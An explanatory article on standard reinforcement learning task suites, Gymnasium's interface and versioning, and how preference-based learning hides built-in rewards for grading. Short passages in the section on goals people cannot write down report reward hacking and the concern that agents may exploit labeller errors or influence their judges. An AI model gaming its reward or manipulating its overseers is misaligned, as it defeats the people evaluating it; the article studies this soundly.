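# Standard reinforcement learning task suites and their adaptation for training agents from human feedback

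## Background on reinforcement learning tasks and learned rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. The agent acts in an environment, a second program that might simulate a robot or run an old video game. Researchers compare learning algorithms on shared collections of environments, whose designers also wrote the formulas that calculate the rewards. Researchers who train agents from human judgements use the same environments but hide the reward from the agent. Instead, they ask people, or a program that stands in for them, which of two short stretches of behaviour is better. Afterwards, they use the hidden reward to check how much the agent learned.

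### Balancing a pole on a cart

In the cart-pole task, an agent pushes a cart left or right along a frictionless track to keep a pole upright. The pole is attached to the cart by a hinge with no motor. The version in common use, CartPole-v1, is documented in *Cart Pole* by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, a widely used package of environments.

At every step in CartPole, the environment sends the agent an observation of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent then chooses an action, 0 to push the cart left or 1 to push it right, always with the same force. The environment simulates the push and returns the next observation and a reward, a single number that in CartPole is +1 on every step.

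One attempt at the task is an episode. It begins with the pole almost upright and each of the four numbers set at random between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or when 500 steps have passed. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so in this task it equals the number of steps the episode lasted, up to a maximum of 500.

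The rule by which an agent picks actions is its policy. "Push towards the side the pole is leaning" is a policy, though not a very good one. In most current work the policy is a neural network that takes in the observation and puts out a probability for each action. Learning means adjusting the policy $\pi$ so that the expected return goes up:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

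Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=1$, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. The algorithm has to infer which actions helped from the rewards that followed, sometimes many steps later, because nobody labels individual pushes as right or wrong.

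The +1 reward per step in CartPole is a design choice. An option in the environment replaces it with 0 on every ordinary step and −1 on the step where the pole falls. Without discounting, an agent that drops the pole at step 10 and one that holds it until step 400 then both get a return of −1. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first gets about −0.91 and the second about −0.02, so the better agent scores higher. Both rewards express the goal of keeping the pole up, but they give a learning algorithm quite different information.

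### Why researchers share tasks

A task suite is a set of environments that researchers release together and use to compare algorithms. Its main use is to ensure that every algorithm is tested on the same tasks. An older version of CartPole, v0, stopped every episode at 200 steps, so the maximum return was 200. In v1, a return of 200 is only 40 percent of the maximum. If two papers each report "200 on CartPole" without giving the version, one agent may have solved the task while the other has only partly learned it.

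*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) put Atari games, board games, simulated robots and small control problems like CartPole behind one interface, so that researchers could run the same learning code on all of them. Its maintainers also promised to give an environment a new version number whenever it changed, because results from before and after a change are not comparable. Eight years later, *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) still named a lack of standardization in both environments and algorithm implementations as an obstacle to research.

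Algorithms can be compared on the same task by final performance or by sample complexity. Final performance is the average return per episode after learning ends. Sample complexity is how much experience the agent needs to reach a given level of performance, for instance the number of episodes before its average return passes a set threshold (475 for CartPole-v1). Brockman and colleagues wanted more attention on sample complexity, since a group with enough computing power can raise final performance almost at will, which turns the comparison into one of hardware. They also pointed out that reinforcement learning, unlike fields such as image classification, usually has no hidden test set, so researchers tune an algorithm on the same environments on which they report its score. They therefore asked Gym users for source code and a write-up, so that others could judge whether the algorithm had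 merely been fitted to the task.

When agents learn from human judgements, evaluation also has to measure how many judgements they need. For some years the field also lacked a standard way to evaluate this kind of learning, and the benchmark *B-Pref* appeared only in 2021. *B-Pref* (2021) explains that the benchmark is needed because, without consistent evaluation, it is hard to see the effect of any one design decision or to compare results across papers. The benchmark uses existing tasks whose rewards were already written.

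### Goals that people can recognize but not write down

CartPole is easy to score because the pole's angle shows whether it is upright. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples of tasks that are harder to score, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A reward for either would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function of camera images and joint positions would identify a clean table, though a person can easily tell by looking. In the same paper, the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips, a behavior for which a reward formula is far from obvious. The training used 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

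*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how roughly specified rewards tend to go wrong. A reward given only on success is often too rare to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. These smaller rewards usually accompany success but don't guarantee it. Agents have collected them without ever reaching the goal, and have quit a game early to avoid losing points. Such behavior, in which the agent maximizes the reward as written but fails to do what the designer intended, is called reward hacking.

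An agent can also learn from demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from them, while imitation learning copies them directly. Both need somebody who can demonstrate the behaviour, which is difficult when the agent has many joints and a non-human shape. Kaufmann and colleagues add that more than one reward function typically fits the same demonstrations, and that these methods struggle to outperform the demonstrator.

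A person could score every step an agent takes, but Christiano and colleagues rule this out as too expensive because their agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, they have people judge a small sample of the agent's behavior and train a second network, the reward model, to predict rewards for the rest. In their experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of what the agent did. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the basic idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. The 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues applied it to harder tasks.

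To judge an agent's behaviour, a labeller watches two clips, each a second or two long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the simulated robots.

Researchers disagree about whether learning rewards from human feedback cures reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues report two concerns from this debate: an agent may learn to exploit mistakes in human judgement, and training may give it an incentive to influence the person who judges it. A learned reward is an estimate of what people would choose, and an agent that optimizes it hard enough is likely to reach situations where the estimate is wrong. This is a good reason to want a check on the result that does not depend on the labellers.

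### From choices to rewards: the Bradley-Terry model

A preference label records which of two clips a person preferred, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for every step. Inferring these rewards from preference labels requires an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry.

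Write $\hat r(o,a)$ for the reward model's output when the agent sees observation $o$ and takes action $a$. For a clip $\sigma$, let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the sum of these outputs over all its steps. The assumption is that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)+\exp \hat R(\sigma^2)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\hat R(\sigma^2)-\hat R(\sigma^1)\big)}$$

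The second form follows from the first on dividing top and bottom by $\exp\hat R(\sigma^1)$.

Suppose the model's rewards add up to 3 over the first clip and to 1 over the second. Then $e^3\approx 20.1$ and $e^1\approx 2.7$, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is $20.1/22.8$, or about 0.88. Sums of 103 and 101 would give the same result, because the probability depends only on the difference between the sums. Equal sums give 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

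Fitting the model means choosing $\hat r$ so that these predictions match the labels people actually gave. The standard measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, a sum over all labelled pairs in the data set $\mathcal D$:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{\mathcal D}\Big(\mu(1)\log p+\mu(2)\log(1-p)\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip of a pair. The label $\mu$ is (1, 0) if the person chose the first clip, (0, 1) if they chose the second, and (½, ½) if they judged the two equal. The dataset excludes pairs of clips that the person could not compare.

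In the example, the loss for the pair is $-\log 0.88\approx 0.13$ if the person picked the first clip and $-\log 0.12\approx 2.13$ if they picked the second. A tie gives the average of the two, 1.13. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the total loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in sums is the predicted probability minus $\mu(1)$, which is −0.12 when the label agrees with the prediction and +0.88 when it does not. A label therefore changes the parameters much more when it contradicts a confident prediction than when it agrees with one. A single label doesn't show which moment in a clip made it better, so the network has to learn this from many pairs in which similar moments appear alongside different ones.

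When the two clips being compared are equally long, the labels cannot determine whether a constant has been added to the reward of every step, because the constant raises both sums by the same amount and leaves every prediction unchanged. On CartPole, a reward model that gives +1 per step predicts the same choices as one that gives −1, but the two would train opposite agents. The first agent would hold the pole up for as long as possible, and the second would drop it at once to stop the losses. Christiano and colleagues set the arbitrary constant by shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero. This shift is harmless when all episodes are equally long, but it can affect what the agent learns when their lengths vary.

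The formula also underestimates how often labellers make mistakes. If the sums differ by 10, it puts the chance of the "wrong" choice at about 1 in 22,000, but a bored or distracted person slips far more often. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10 percent chance that the labeller answers at random, so no predicted probability can go above 0.95. One slip on such a pair adds about 10 to the loss under the plain formula, enough to distort the fit, but only about 3 with the correction.

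Other variants, such as Kaufmann and colleagues' version, discount rewards within the clip, but the basic model and loss have changed little since 2017. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) presents them as the standard form of preference-based learning. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies them to self-driving cars, with annotators choosing the more ethically appropriate of two drives.

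### Withholding the reward and keeping it for grading

A low loss shows that the reward model predicts people's choices well on the clips they saw, but not that an agent trained on the model behaves well. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers fit the model to compare clips but then use it to train a policy, which may perform poorly. Finding out how well the agent behaves requires grading its behaviour directly.

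When nobody can write down the goal as a reward function, people have to grade the agent's behavior by watching it. Christiano and colleagues did this for the backflips, describing the goal in words and publishing videos. They say their method would be of practical use for goals like this, but grading by eye makes it difficult to tell whether one algorithm beat another by 5 percent.

In the standard formalism, a Markov decision process, a task has six parts: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function, the distribution of starting states and the discount factor. Most of this research hides the reward function from the learner and leaves the other five parts unchanged. The agent acts in the ordinary Atari game or robot simulation, but its rewards come from a reward model fitted to preference labels ([the other parts of the training loop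 are described later](#)). The environment still computes the built-in reward but doesn't show it to the agent. At the end, the researcher adds up the built-in reward and compares the total with that of an agent trained on it directly.

Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. If a task's built-in reward generates the labels in this sense, an agent that has learned what the labellers want should also earn a high built-in return, ideally close to what training directly on that reward achieves. A program can also replace the labeller by choosing the clip with the higher built-in reward, which makes experiments fast and repeatable. Real people's choices match the built-in reward less closely, because they work from a sentence or two of instructions and may not value exactly what the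 formula rewards.

The grade shows how well an agent learned from the labels only if they were its sole source of information about the goal, and ordinary tasks were not designed to ensure this. The appendix to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* identifies two other sources, episodes that end when the agent fails and game screens that display the score. CartPole is an extreme case of the first. Its reward is the same on every step, so only the timing of the episode's end carries information about the goal. An agent that receives a constant 0.3 per step in place of the true reward can still learn to balance the pole for all 500 steps without any labels.

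## How environments are packaged, versioned and documented

A researcher who wants to withhold a reward first needs to know where the environment returns it. In OpenAI Gym and its successor Gymnasium, one function call returns the reward, the next observation and the signals that indicate whether the episode has ended.

### Make, reset and step

The Hopper, the one-legged robot that learned backflips, needs only a few lines of Python to run for one episode:

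```python
import gymnasium as gym

env = gym.make("Hopper-v5")
obs, info = env.reset(seed=42)
episode_over = False
while not episode_over:
    action = env.action_space.sample()
    obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    episode_over = terminated or truncated
```

The function `make` builds the environment from its name, and `reset` puts the robot in a starting position and returns the first observation. The seed fixes the random numbers so that another researcher gets the same start. Older Gym code set the seed in a separate call, and the Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* lists unreliable seeding among the reasons for changing the interface. Each call to `step` carries out one action. Here `sample()` picks the action at random, but a learning agent would use its policy to choose.

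Every environment also has an action space and an observation space, which describe the form of its actions and observations. CartPole's action space is `Discrete(2)`, meaning one of two integers. Hopper's is `Box(-1.0, 1.0, (3,), float32)`, meaning three real numbers between −1 and 1. A programmer can use these descriptions to set the size of a neural network automatically, so the same learning code runs on a robot and on a video game.

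The last of the five values that `step` returns is `info`, a dictionary of extra details. For the Hopper, it contains the robot's horizontal position and each term of the reward separately. Learning algorithms normally ignore `info`, but a researcher who withholds the reward from the agent must also withhold `info`.

In a Markov decision process the reward function is a separate part, but `step` computes the next state, the observation and the reward together, so a researcher who wants to change only the reward has to intercept the value that `step` returns. Towers and colleagues describe a second interface, `FuncEnv`, which has a separate function for each, so a researcher could replace the reward function alone.

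### Terminated and truncated

An episode can end because of the state the agent has reached, such as when the pole falls in CartPole, or because time has run out. Gymnasium sets `terminated` to true in the first case and `truncated` in the second. Before version 0.26, Gym used a single flag, `done`, for both cases and recorded the difference only in `info`, where most users overlooked it.

The difference matters because most algorithms learn by bootstrapping, which means that they use one estimate to improve another. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from there on. After a step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate towards a target:

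$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminated}\\ r+\gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including truncation}\end{cases}$$

A terminated episode has no further rewards, so the value of what follows is zero, whereas in a truncated episode the agent could have continued to receive rewards.

Take an agent that balances the pole in CartPole perfectly, with $\gamma=0.99$. It earns 1 on every step, so the value of an upright pole is $1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots=100$. At step 500 the time limit stops the episode. The correct target is $1+0.99\times100=100$, but code that treats every `done` as a termination computes a target of 1. CartPole's observation has no clock in it, so an upright pole at step 500 looks exactly like an upright pole at step 50, and the network has to fit both targets with one number. If all upright states count as a single state, the estimate settles where

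$$V=1+0.99\times\tfrac{499}{500}\times V,\qquad\text{so } V\approx 83.5$$

With the 200-step limit of CartPole-v0, the same mistake gives about 66.9. An agent that always drops the pole early never reaches the limit, so the error appears only once the agent is good at the task.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) reports this pattern in simulated robots trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common learning algorithm). On tasks such as Walker2d and Humanoid, standard PPO at first performed about as well as a version given the remaining time as an input, then levelled off as more of its episodes reached the time limit.

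"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" recommends including the time remaining in the agent's observation if the agent has a fixed time to perform. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the algorithm should instead bootstrap from the estimated value of the state where the episode was cut off. In the Hopper task, an agent that observed the time remaining learned to throw itself forward and fall in its last moments to gain distance. An agent trained with bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

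The mistake was common. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022 only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" handled truncation correctly (DQN, or deep Q-network, is another standard algorithm). Gymnasium's developers could have attached the missing information to `done` without breaking existing programs, but they decided against this because faulty code would then have kept running without warning. Returning five values instead of four made old code fail, so programmers had to look at it.

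### Names, version numbers and time limits

Gymnasium finds an environment by looking up its name in a registry. Anyone can add an entry:

```python
gym.register(
    id="lab/ShortHopper-v0",
    entry_point="gymnasium.envs.mujoco.hopper_v5:HopperEnv",
    max_episode_steps=200,
)
```

The Farama Foundation's *Make and register* specifies that an environment's name can begin with a namespace and end with a version number. For example, an entry in the namespace `lab` can reuse the Hopper program but stop each episode after 200 steps. CartPole-v0 and CartPole-v1 likewise run the same program with different step limits.

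The limit is therefore part of the registry entry, not the program itself. When `make` builds CartPole-v1, it wraps the program in several layers of code, and Python prints the result as `<TimeLimit<OrderEnforcing<PassiveEnvChecker<CartPoleEnv<CartPole-v1>>>>>`. The two middle layers catch programming errors, such as calling `step` before `reset`. The outer layer, `TimeLimit`, counts steps and sends the `truncated` signal. According to the Farama Foundation's *Misc Wrappers*, no other part of the stack sends this signal unless the environment defines its own truncation. Removing the layers with `.unwrapped` also removes the time limit, so an agent that balances the pole perfectly never finishes an episode.

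Gymnasium keeps Gym's rule that a changed environment gets a new version number, and the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* give several examples. Lunar Lander went from v2 to v3 partly because `reset` did not completely clear the simulated world, which could make supposedly identical runs differ. Taxi went to v4 in April 2026 because its rain option did not work as documented. Car Racing went to v3 when its developers made completing the track a termination instead of a truncation. Towers and colleagues illustrate why this distinction matters with a race. If the episode terminates at the finish line, an agent loses nothing by crossing it in a way that would lead to a crash, but if the episode is truncated there, the agent should drive as though the race will continue.

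### Wrappers

`TimeLimit` is an example of a wrapper, code placed around an environment that changes what goes in or comes out without editing the environment. Gym's *Wrappers* covers three common uses: changing the agent's actions before they reach the environment, changing the observations and changing the rewards. The following wrapper withholds the built-in reward and saves it for grading:

```python
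class HideReward(gym.Wrapper):
    def step(self, action):
        obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = self.env.step(action)
        info["builtin_reward"] = reward
        return obs, 0.0, terminated, truncated, info

env = HideReward(gym.make("Hopper-v5"))
```

The learning algorithm now receives a reward of zero on every step, and the evaluation code can add up the true rewards from `info`. To train on a reward model, the researcher would return the model's output instead of `0.0`. Gymnasium's simpler `RewardWrapper` class handles only the reward, so it could not save a copy in `info`. `HideReward` passes on `terminated` unchanged, so the agent can still learn from when its episodes end. Preventing this requires [a separate wrapper](#).

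Wrappers can be nested, and their order matters. For example, `RecordEpisodeStatistics`, which adds up the rewards in each episode, records the true return if it is inside `HideReward` and zero if it is outside.

A wrapper can also change a task without changing the task's name. The standard preprocessing wrapper for Atari games has an option, off by default, that ends the episode whenever the agent loses a life. Agents in two papers can therefore train on the same version of a game but with episodes of very different lengths. Until the April 2026 release, an error made the wrapper that rescales rewards for parallel environments work differently from the one for a single environment. The correction changed the rewards that some agents train on, but no environment needed a new version number.

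### What a documentation page states

Reproducing a result or replacing a reward with human judgements requires an exact description of the task. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page is a good example of one.

The documentation for Hopper begins with the action and observation spaces. Each action consists of three torques, applied at the thigh, leg and foot joints. The observation has 11 numbers: the height of the torso, four angles and six velocities. By default, it leaves out the horizontal position to encourage a way of moving that works anywhere along the track.

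Next comes the reward for each step:

$$r = \underbrace{1}_{\text{healthy}} + \underbrace{\frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t}}_{\text{forward speed}} - \underbrace{0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2}_{\text{control cost}}$$

A step lasts 0.008 seconds. A Hopper that moves forward at 2 metres per second with all three torques at full strength earns $1+2-0.003=2.997$ per step. One that stands still earns about 1,000 points over a whole episode, so a return of 1,000 can mean that the agent has not learned to hop. The documentation page also lists a reward threshold of 3,800, which requires an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second.

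A researcher can use the formula and the list of observations to work out whether a reward model could learn this reward. A model could very nearly learn it, because the observation includes the height, torso angle and forward velocity, and the model also receives the action. If a reward depended on something missing from the observation, even perfect labels might not be enough for a model to learn it.

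Each episode starts with the robot upright at a height of 1.25 metres, with random noise of up to 0.005 added to every position and velocity. The page specifies uniform noise, but the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* overview describes the noise in all these environments as Gaussian, so even careful documentation is worth checking against the code.

A Hopper episode terminates when the torso drops to 0.7 metres or lower, when it tilts 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) or more, or when another state variable leaves a very wide range. Otherwise, the episode is truncated after 1,000 steps. The Hopper cannot do a backflip under these rules, because the episode ends as soon as it begins to turn over. To train a backflip, a researcher has to set `terminate_when_unhealthy` to false.

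The page ends with a history of versions v0 to v5. Version v1 moved to 1,000-step episodes, and v5 corrected an error in the reward.

### When a new version changes the results

The Hopper and ten related environments run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator. *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, from the Farama Foundation, describes the changes between v4 and v5, which came out with Gymnasium 1.0.0 in October 2024. The right foot of Walker2d, a two-legged robot, had a friction of 0.9 and now has 1.9, the same as the left. A penalty for contact forces was always zero before v5, which calculates it correctly. The Hopper used to receive its +1 for being healthy even on the step where it fell, and v5 no longer gives it that point. With default settings the episode ends on that step, so the correction removes only one point per fall, but the developers report that robots learn faster as a result. Other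 changes made training with PPO 5 to 7 percent faster on Ant, Humanoid and HumanoidStandup.

An environment can also change without a new version number, because it depends on other software. The v2 observation for Ant, a four-legged robot, has 111 numbers, 84 of which describe contact forces. JamesKCS (2022), a GitHub user, ran Ant-v2 for 10 million random steps and found that all 84 stayed at zero. In *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* on GitHub, users had already traced the fault to MuJoCo 2.0 and noted that it also changed the rewards of Ant and Humanoid. The Farama Foundation now advises anyone who reports results with contact forces on Ant-v3 or earlier to use an older version of the software that connects Python to MuJoCo. Pusher-v4, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target, had a worse problem under MuJoCo 3, where the object was lighter than air. The developers disabled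 that combination.

The best-measured case is Meta-World, a suite of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. After its release, its developers replaced the original rewards, V1, with a new set, V2, which keeps the reward for each step between 0 and 10. On the task of picking up an object and placing it at a target, per-step rewards under V1 reached about 1,200. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) attributed a mismatch with Meta-World's original scores to this change, but other papers continued to compare results across the two sets.

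*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage by training the same methods on both. The table gives success rates in percent for three methods that learn ten tasks at once. The published figures all come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE, one of the three methods.

| Method | Published | Rewards behind the published figure | Rerun with V1 | Rerun with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
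| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | V1 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | V2 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | V2 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

MOORE's published score is 17 points higher than Soft Modularization's, but when both train on V2 rewards, Soft Modularization leads by 1.7 points, which is too small a gap to establish a winner. The reward version does not explain every difference between published and rerun scores, since PaCo's rerun on V2 still scores 12 points below its published result.

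An agent succeeds by completing the task, whichever reward it trained on, so the gap between V1 and V2 comes from learning rather than scoring. McLean and colleagues think V2 is easier because its rewards are on a similar scale across tasks, which helps a single network estimate values for all of them. The gap also depends on the algorithm, so no fixed adjustment could convert old scores into new ones. Among methods that learn to adapt to new tasks, RL² did much worse on V1, while MAML showed no statistically significant difference.

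Some old results may be impossible to check. A fourth method, PCGrad, had a published success rate of 90 percent on the ten tasks, but McLean and colleagues measured only 70.5 percent. They suspect the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that no longer exists.

An unannounced change to the reward could do even more harm in research on learning from preferences. If a simulated teacher compares clips by their built-in reward, the change alters both the labels the agent learns from and its final score.

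McLean and colleagues responded by restoring the V1 rewards as an option alongside V2, and they urge researchers to rerun competing methods instead of copying published numbers. An environment name such as `reach-v3` does not indicate which rewards were used, so papers have to report the reward version as well.

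## The main task suites and what they reward

Most research on learning from human judgements takes its tasks from five suites: classic control, the Atari games, Gym's MuJoCo robots, the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World. Their rewards range from a constant to a product of several terms, and the rule that ends an episode often matters as much as the reward formula.

### Classic control

The classic control suite has four small physics problems: CartPole, Mountain Car, Acrobot and Pendulum. Towers and colleagues describe them as quick checks for a new implementation of an algorithm.

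CartPole pays +1 per step, so a good agent makes its episodes long. In Mountain Car a good agent makes them short. A car sits at the bottom of a valley, and the agent has to drive it to a flag on the right-hand hill. The agent observes the car's position and velocity and chooses to accelerate left, accelerate right or coast. It receives −1 on every step until it reaches the flag or 200 steps have passed. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* gives the rule for the velocity:

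$$v_{t+1}=v_t+0.001\,(a_t-1)-0.0025\cos(3x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the position and $a_t$ is 0, 1 or 2. The engine adds at most 0.001 per step, while gravity subtracts up to 0.0025 on the steepest part of the slope. The car therefore cannot drive straight up and must first back up the left-hand hill to gather speed. An agent that acts at random almost never reaches the flag, so nearly all its early episodes return −200 and give it nothing to learn from. Towers and colleagues single out the task as hard to solve without a deliberate method of exploration.

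Acrobot, which has a similar reward, consists of two linked rods hanging from a fixed pivot, with a motor at the joint between them. The agent observes the angles and angular velocities and chooses one of three torques. It gets −1 per step until the free end swings about one rod's length above the pivot, which gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. Episodes are limited to 500 steps, and the Farama Foundation sets the reward threshold at −100.

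Pendulum is the only one of the four whose reward shows at every moment how well the agent is doing. A single rod starts at a random angle, and the agent applies a torque $\tau$ between −2 and 2 to swing it upright. With $\theta$ as the angle from vertical, the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* defines the reward as

$$r=-(\theta^2+0.1\,\dot\theta^2+0.001\,\tau^2)$$

A rod that hangs motionless earns $-\pi^2\approx-9.87$ per step, or about −1,974 over the fixed 200-step episode, and a rod balanced upright earns 0. In the other three tasks the reward is constant until the end, so an agent's return depends almost entirely on when the episode stops. This dependence becomes a problem [when researchers try to hide the goal](#).

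### The Arcade Learning Environment

The Arcade Learning Environment runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, in an emulator. The agent sees the screen as a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels and picks one of up to 18 combinations of joystick and button. The reward is the change in the game's score since the last step. Its scale varies widely between games because their makers chose the scoring to entertain players. A point in Pong is worth 1, while an event in another game can be worth thousands. An episode ends when the game is over, and most researchers also stop it after 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play at 60 frames per second.

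Researchers rarely train agents on the raw game. The Farama Foundation provides a wrapper that does most of the standard preprocessing. It first applies frame skipping, which repeats each action the agent chooses for four frames and shows the agent only the result. This leaves 15 decisions per second and saves a good deal of computation. Some games draw certain objects, such as missiles, only on alternate frames, so the wrapper keeps the brighter value of each pixel from the last two frames to stop them from vanishing. It then converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels, reducing about 100,000 numbers to about 7,000.

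A single image of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so researchers add a second wrapper for frame stacking, which gives the network the last four processed images at once.

Reward clipping replaces every positive reward with +1 and every negative one with −1, so that the same learning settings work on games with very different scores. However, the agent can no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet earns 10 points and eating a ghost earns at least 200, but after clipping both are worth 1. Even in ordinary Atari research, then, researchers train agents on clipped rewards, which teach them to score often, but grade them on the unclipped score.

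Many games take no points away when the player loses a life, so the agent receives no immediate penalty. Some researchers therefore end the training episode whenever a life is lost. The algorithm then sets the value of everything afterwards to zero, which in effect penalizes losing a life. In their 2018 guidelines, Machado and colleagues advise against this practice.

The emulator is deterministic, so an agent could in principle memorize a winning sequence of button presses. To prevent this, the wrapper begins each episode with a random number of idle actions, up to 30. Current versions of the games also repeat the agent's previous action instead of its chosen one a quarter of the time, a technique called sticky actions.

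### The Gym MuJoCo robots

Most of Gymnasium's eleven MuJoCo tasks reward a robot for moving forward. The agent observes joint angles and velocities and sets the torque at each joint. Under the Farama Foundation's formula, the Hopper earns 1 point per step for staying healthy, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort.

The effort term has almost no effect, since it subtracts at most 3 points over an episode in which a good agent earns more than 3,000. The health bonus matters far more because the episode ends when the robot falls. A Hopper that throws itself forward at 3 metres per second and falls after 60 steps earns about 240 points, while one that stands still for all 1,000 steps earns about 1,000. If the reward were speed alone and the episode continued after a fall, sliding along the ground would earn as much as hopping at the same speed.

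Other robots in the suite follow different rules. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, has no health bonus, and falling does not end its episode. Researchers report the average return for each robot separately, and there is no maximum. A strong agent earns about 3,500 on Hopper and more than 10,000 on HalfCheetah, but returns on different robots are not comparable.

### The DeepMind Control Suite

The DeepMind Control Suite, released in 2018, uses the same simulator and many similar robots. Nearly all its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and nearly all its episodes last 1,000 steps, so the best possible return is 1,000 for nearly every task.

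They built most of the rewards from a function called `tolerance`. It returns 1 when a quantity is within a desired range. Outside the range it either falls off gradually or drops straight to 0, depending on the task. For Walker, a two-legged robot, *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarizes the rewards roughly as

$$\begin{aligned}R_{\text{stand}}&=\text{tolerance}(\text{height},(1.2,\infty))\\R_{\text{walk}}&=R_{\text{stand}}\times\text{tolerance}(\text{speed},(1,\infty))\end{aligned}$$

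Rewards between 0 and 1 are easy to combine by multiplication because their product stays in the same range. A zero in either term makes the whole reward zero, whereas in Gym's sum, extra speed can make up for a lost bonus.

The suite's Hopper has a task called "hop" with a reward of this kind. In the suite's code, the first factor is 1 if the torso is at least 0.6 metres above the foot and 0 otherwise. The second rises in a straight line from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 2 metres per second, and stays at 1 for any higher speed. The same behaviour therefore earns very different rewards in the two suites (leaving out Gym's effort cost):

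| Behaviour during one step | Gym Hopper | DeepMind Control Suite Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hops at 1.5 m/s | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Hops at 3 m/s | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Lies on the ground | Episode has ended | 0, and the episode continues |

The Gym Hopper starts upright, while the DeepMind suite's Hopper starts in a random pose and usually has to get up first. An untrained agent in Gym collects a point for every step before it falls, but in the DeepMind suite it may act for a long time without receiving any reward.

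The suite's tasks range from a state of 3 numbers and an action of 1 to a state of 223 numbers and an action of 38, according to *V-Simba* (2026), which introduces an agent that learns from camera images. Several tasks can use the same robot. For example, *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* turns "run" into "run backwards" for the suite's Cheetah by changing the sign of the speed in the reward. The robot and its physics stay the same and only the reward defines the goal, so such tasks are convenient for testing whether an agent can learn a goal from labels.

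### Meta-World

In Meta-World, a robot arm performs tabletop tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. The agent observes 39 numbers: the position of the hand, the opening of the gripper, and the positions and orientations of up to two objects, each for the current and previous steps, plus the location of the goal. Each action has four numbers, three to move the hand and one to open or close the gripper.

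The built-in reward guides the arm through the stages of a task, for instance by rewarding it for approaching an object, then gripping it, then moving it towards the target. An episode lasts 500 steps even if the arm finishes early, so the V2 rewards add up to at most 5,000.

The usual score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm completes the task. For many tasks, this means bringing an object within a few centimetres of its target. An arm can earn reward without succeeding. If it grips an object and holds it near the target, earning 5 points per step, it finishes with 2,500 points and a success rate of zero. The success rate therefore gives researchers who withhold the reward a second, independent way to grade the agent.

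| Suite | Observations | Actions | Reward per step | Episode end | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic control | 2 to 6 numbers | 2 or 3 choices; one torque in Pendulum | Constant until the end; distance from upright in Pendulum | Failure, success or time limit; only the time limit in Pendulum | Average return |
| Arcade Learning Environment | Screen images | Up to 18 choices | Change in game score | Game over or 108,000 frames | Score relative to a human player |
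| Gym MuJoCo | Joint positions and velocities (11 numbers for Hopper) | Torques (3 for Hopper) | Usually speed plus health bonus minus effort | A fall, for some robots; otherwise usually 1,000 steps | Average return, no maximum |
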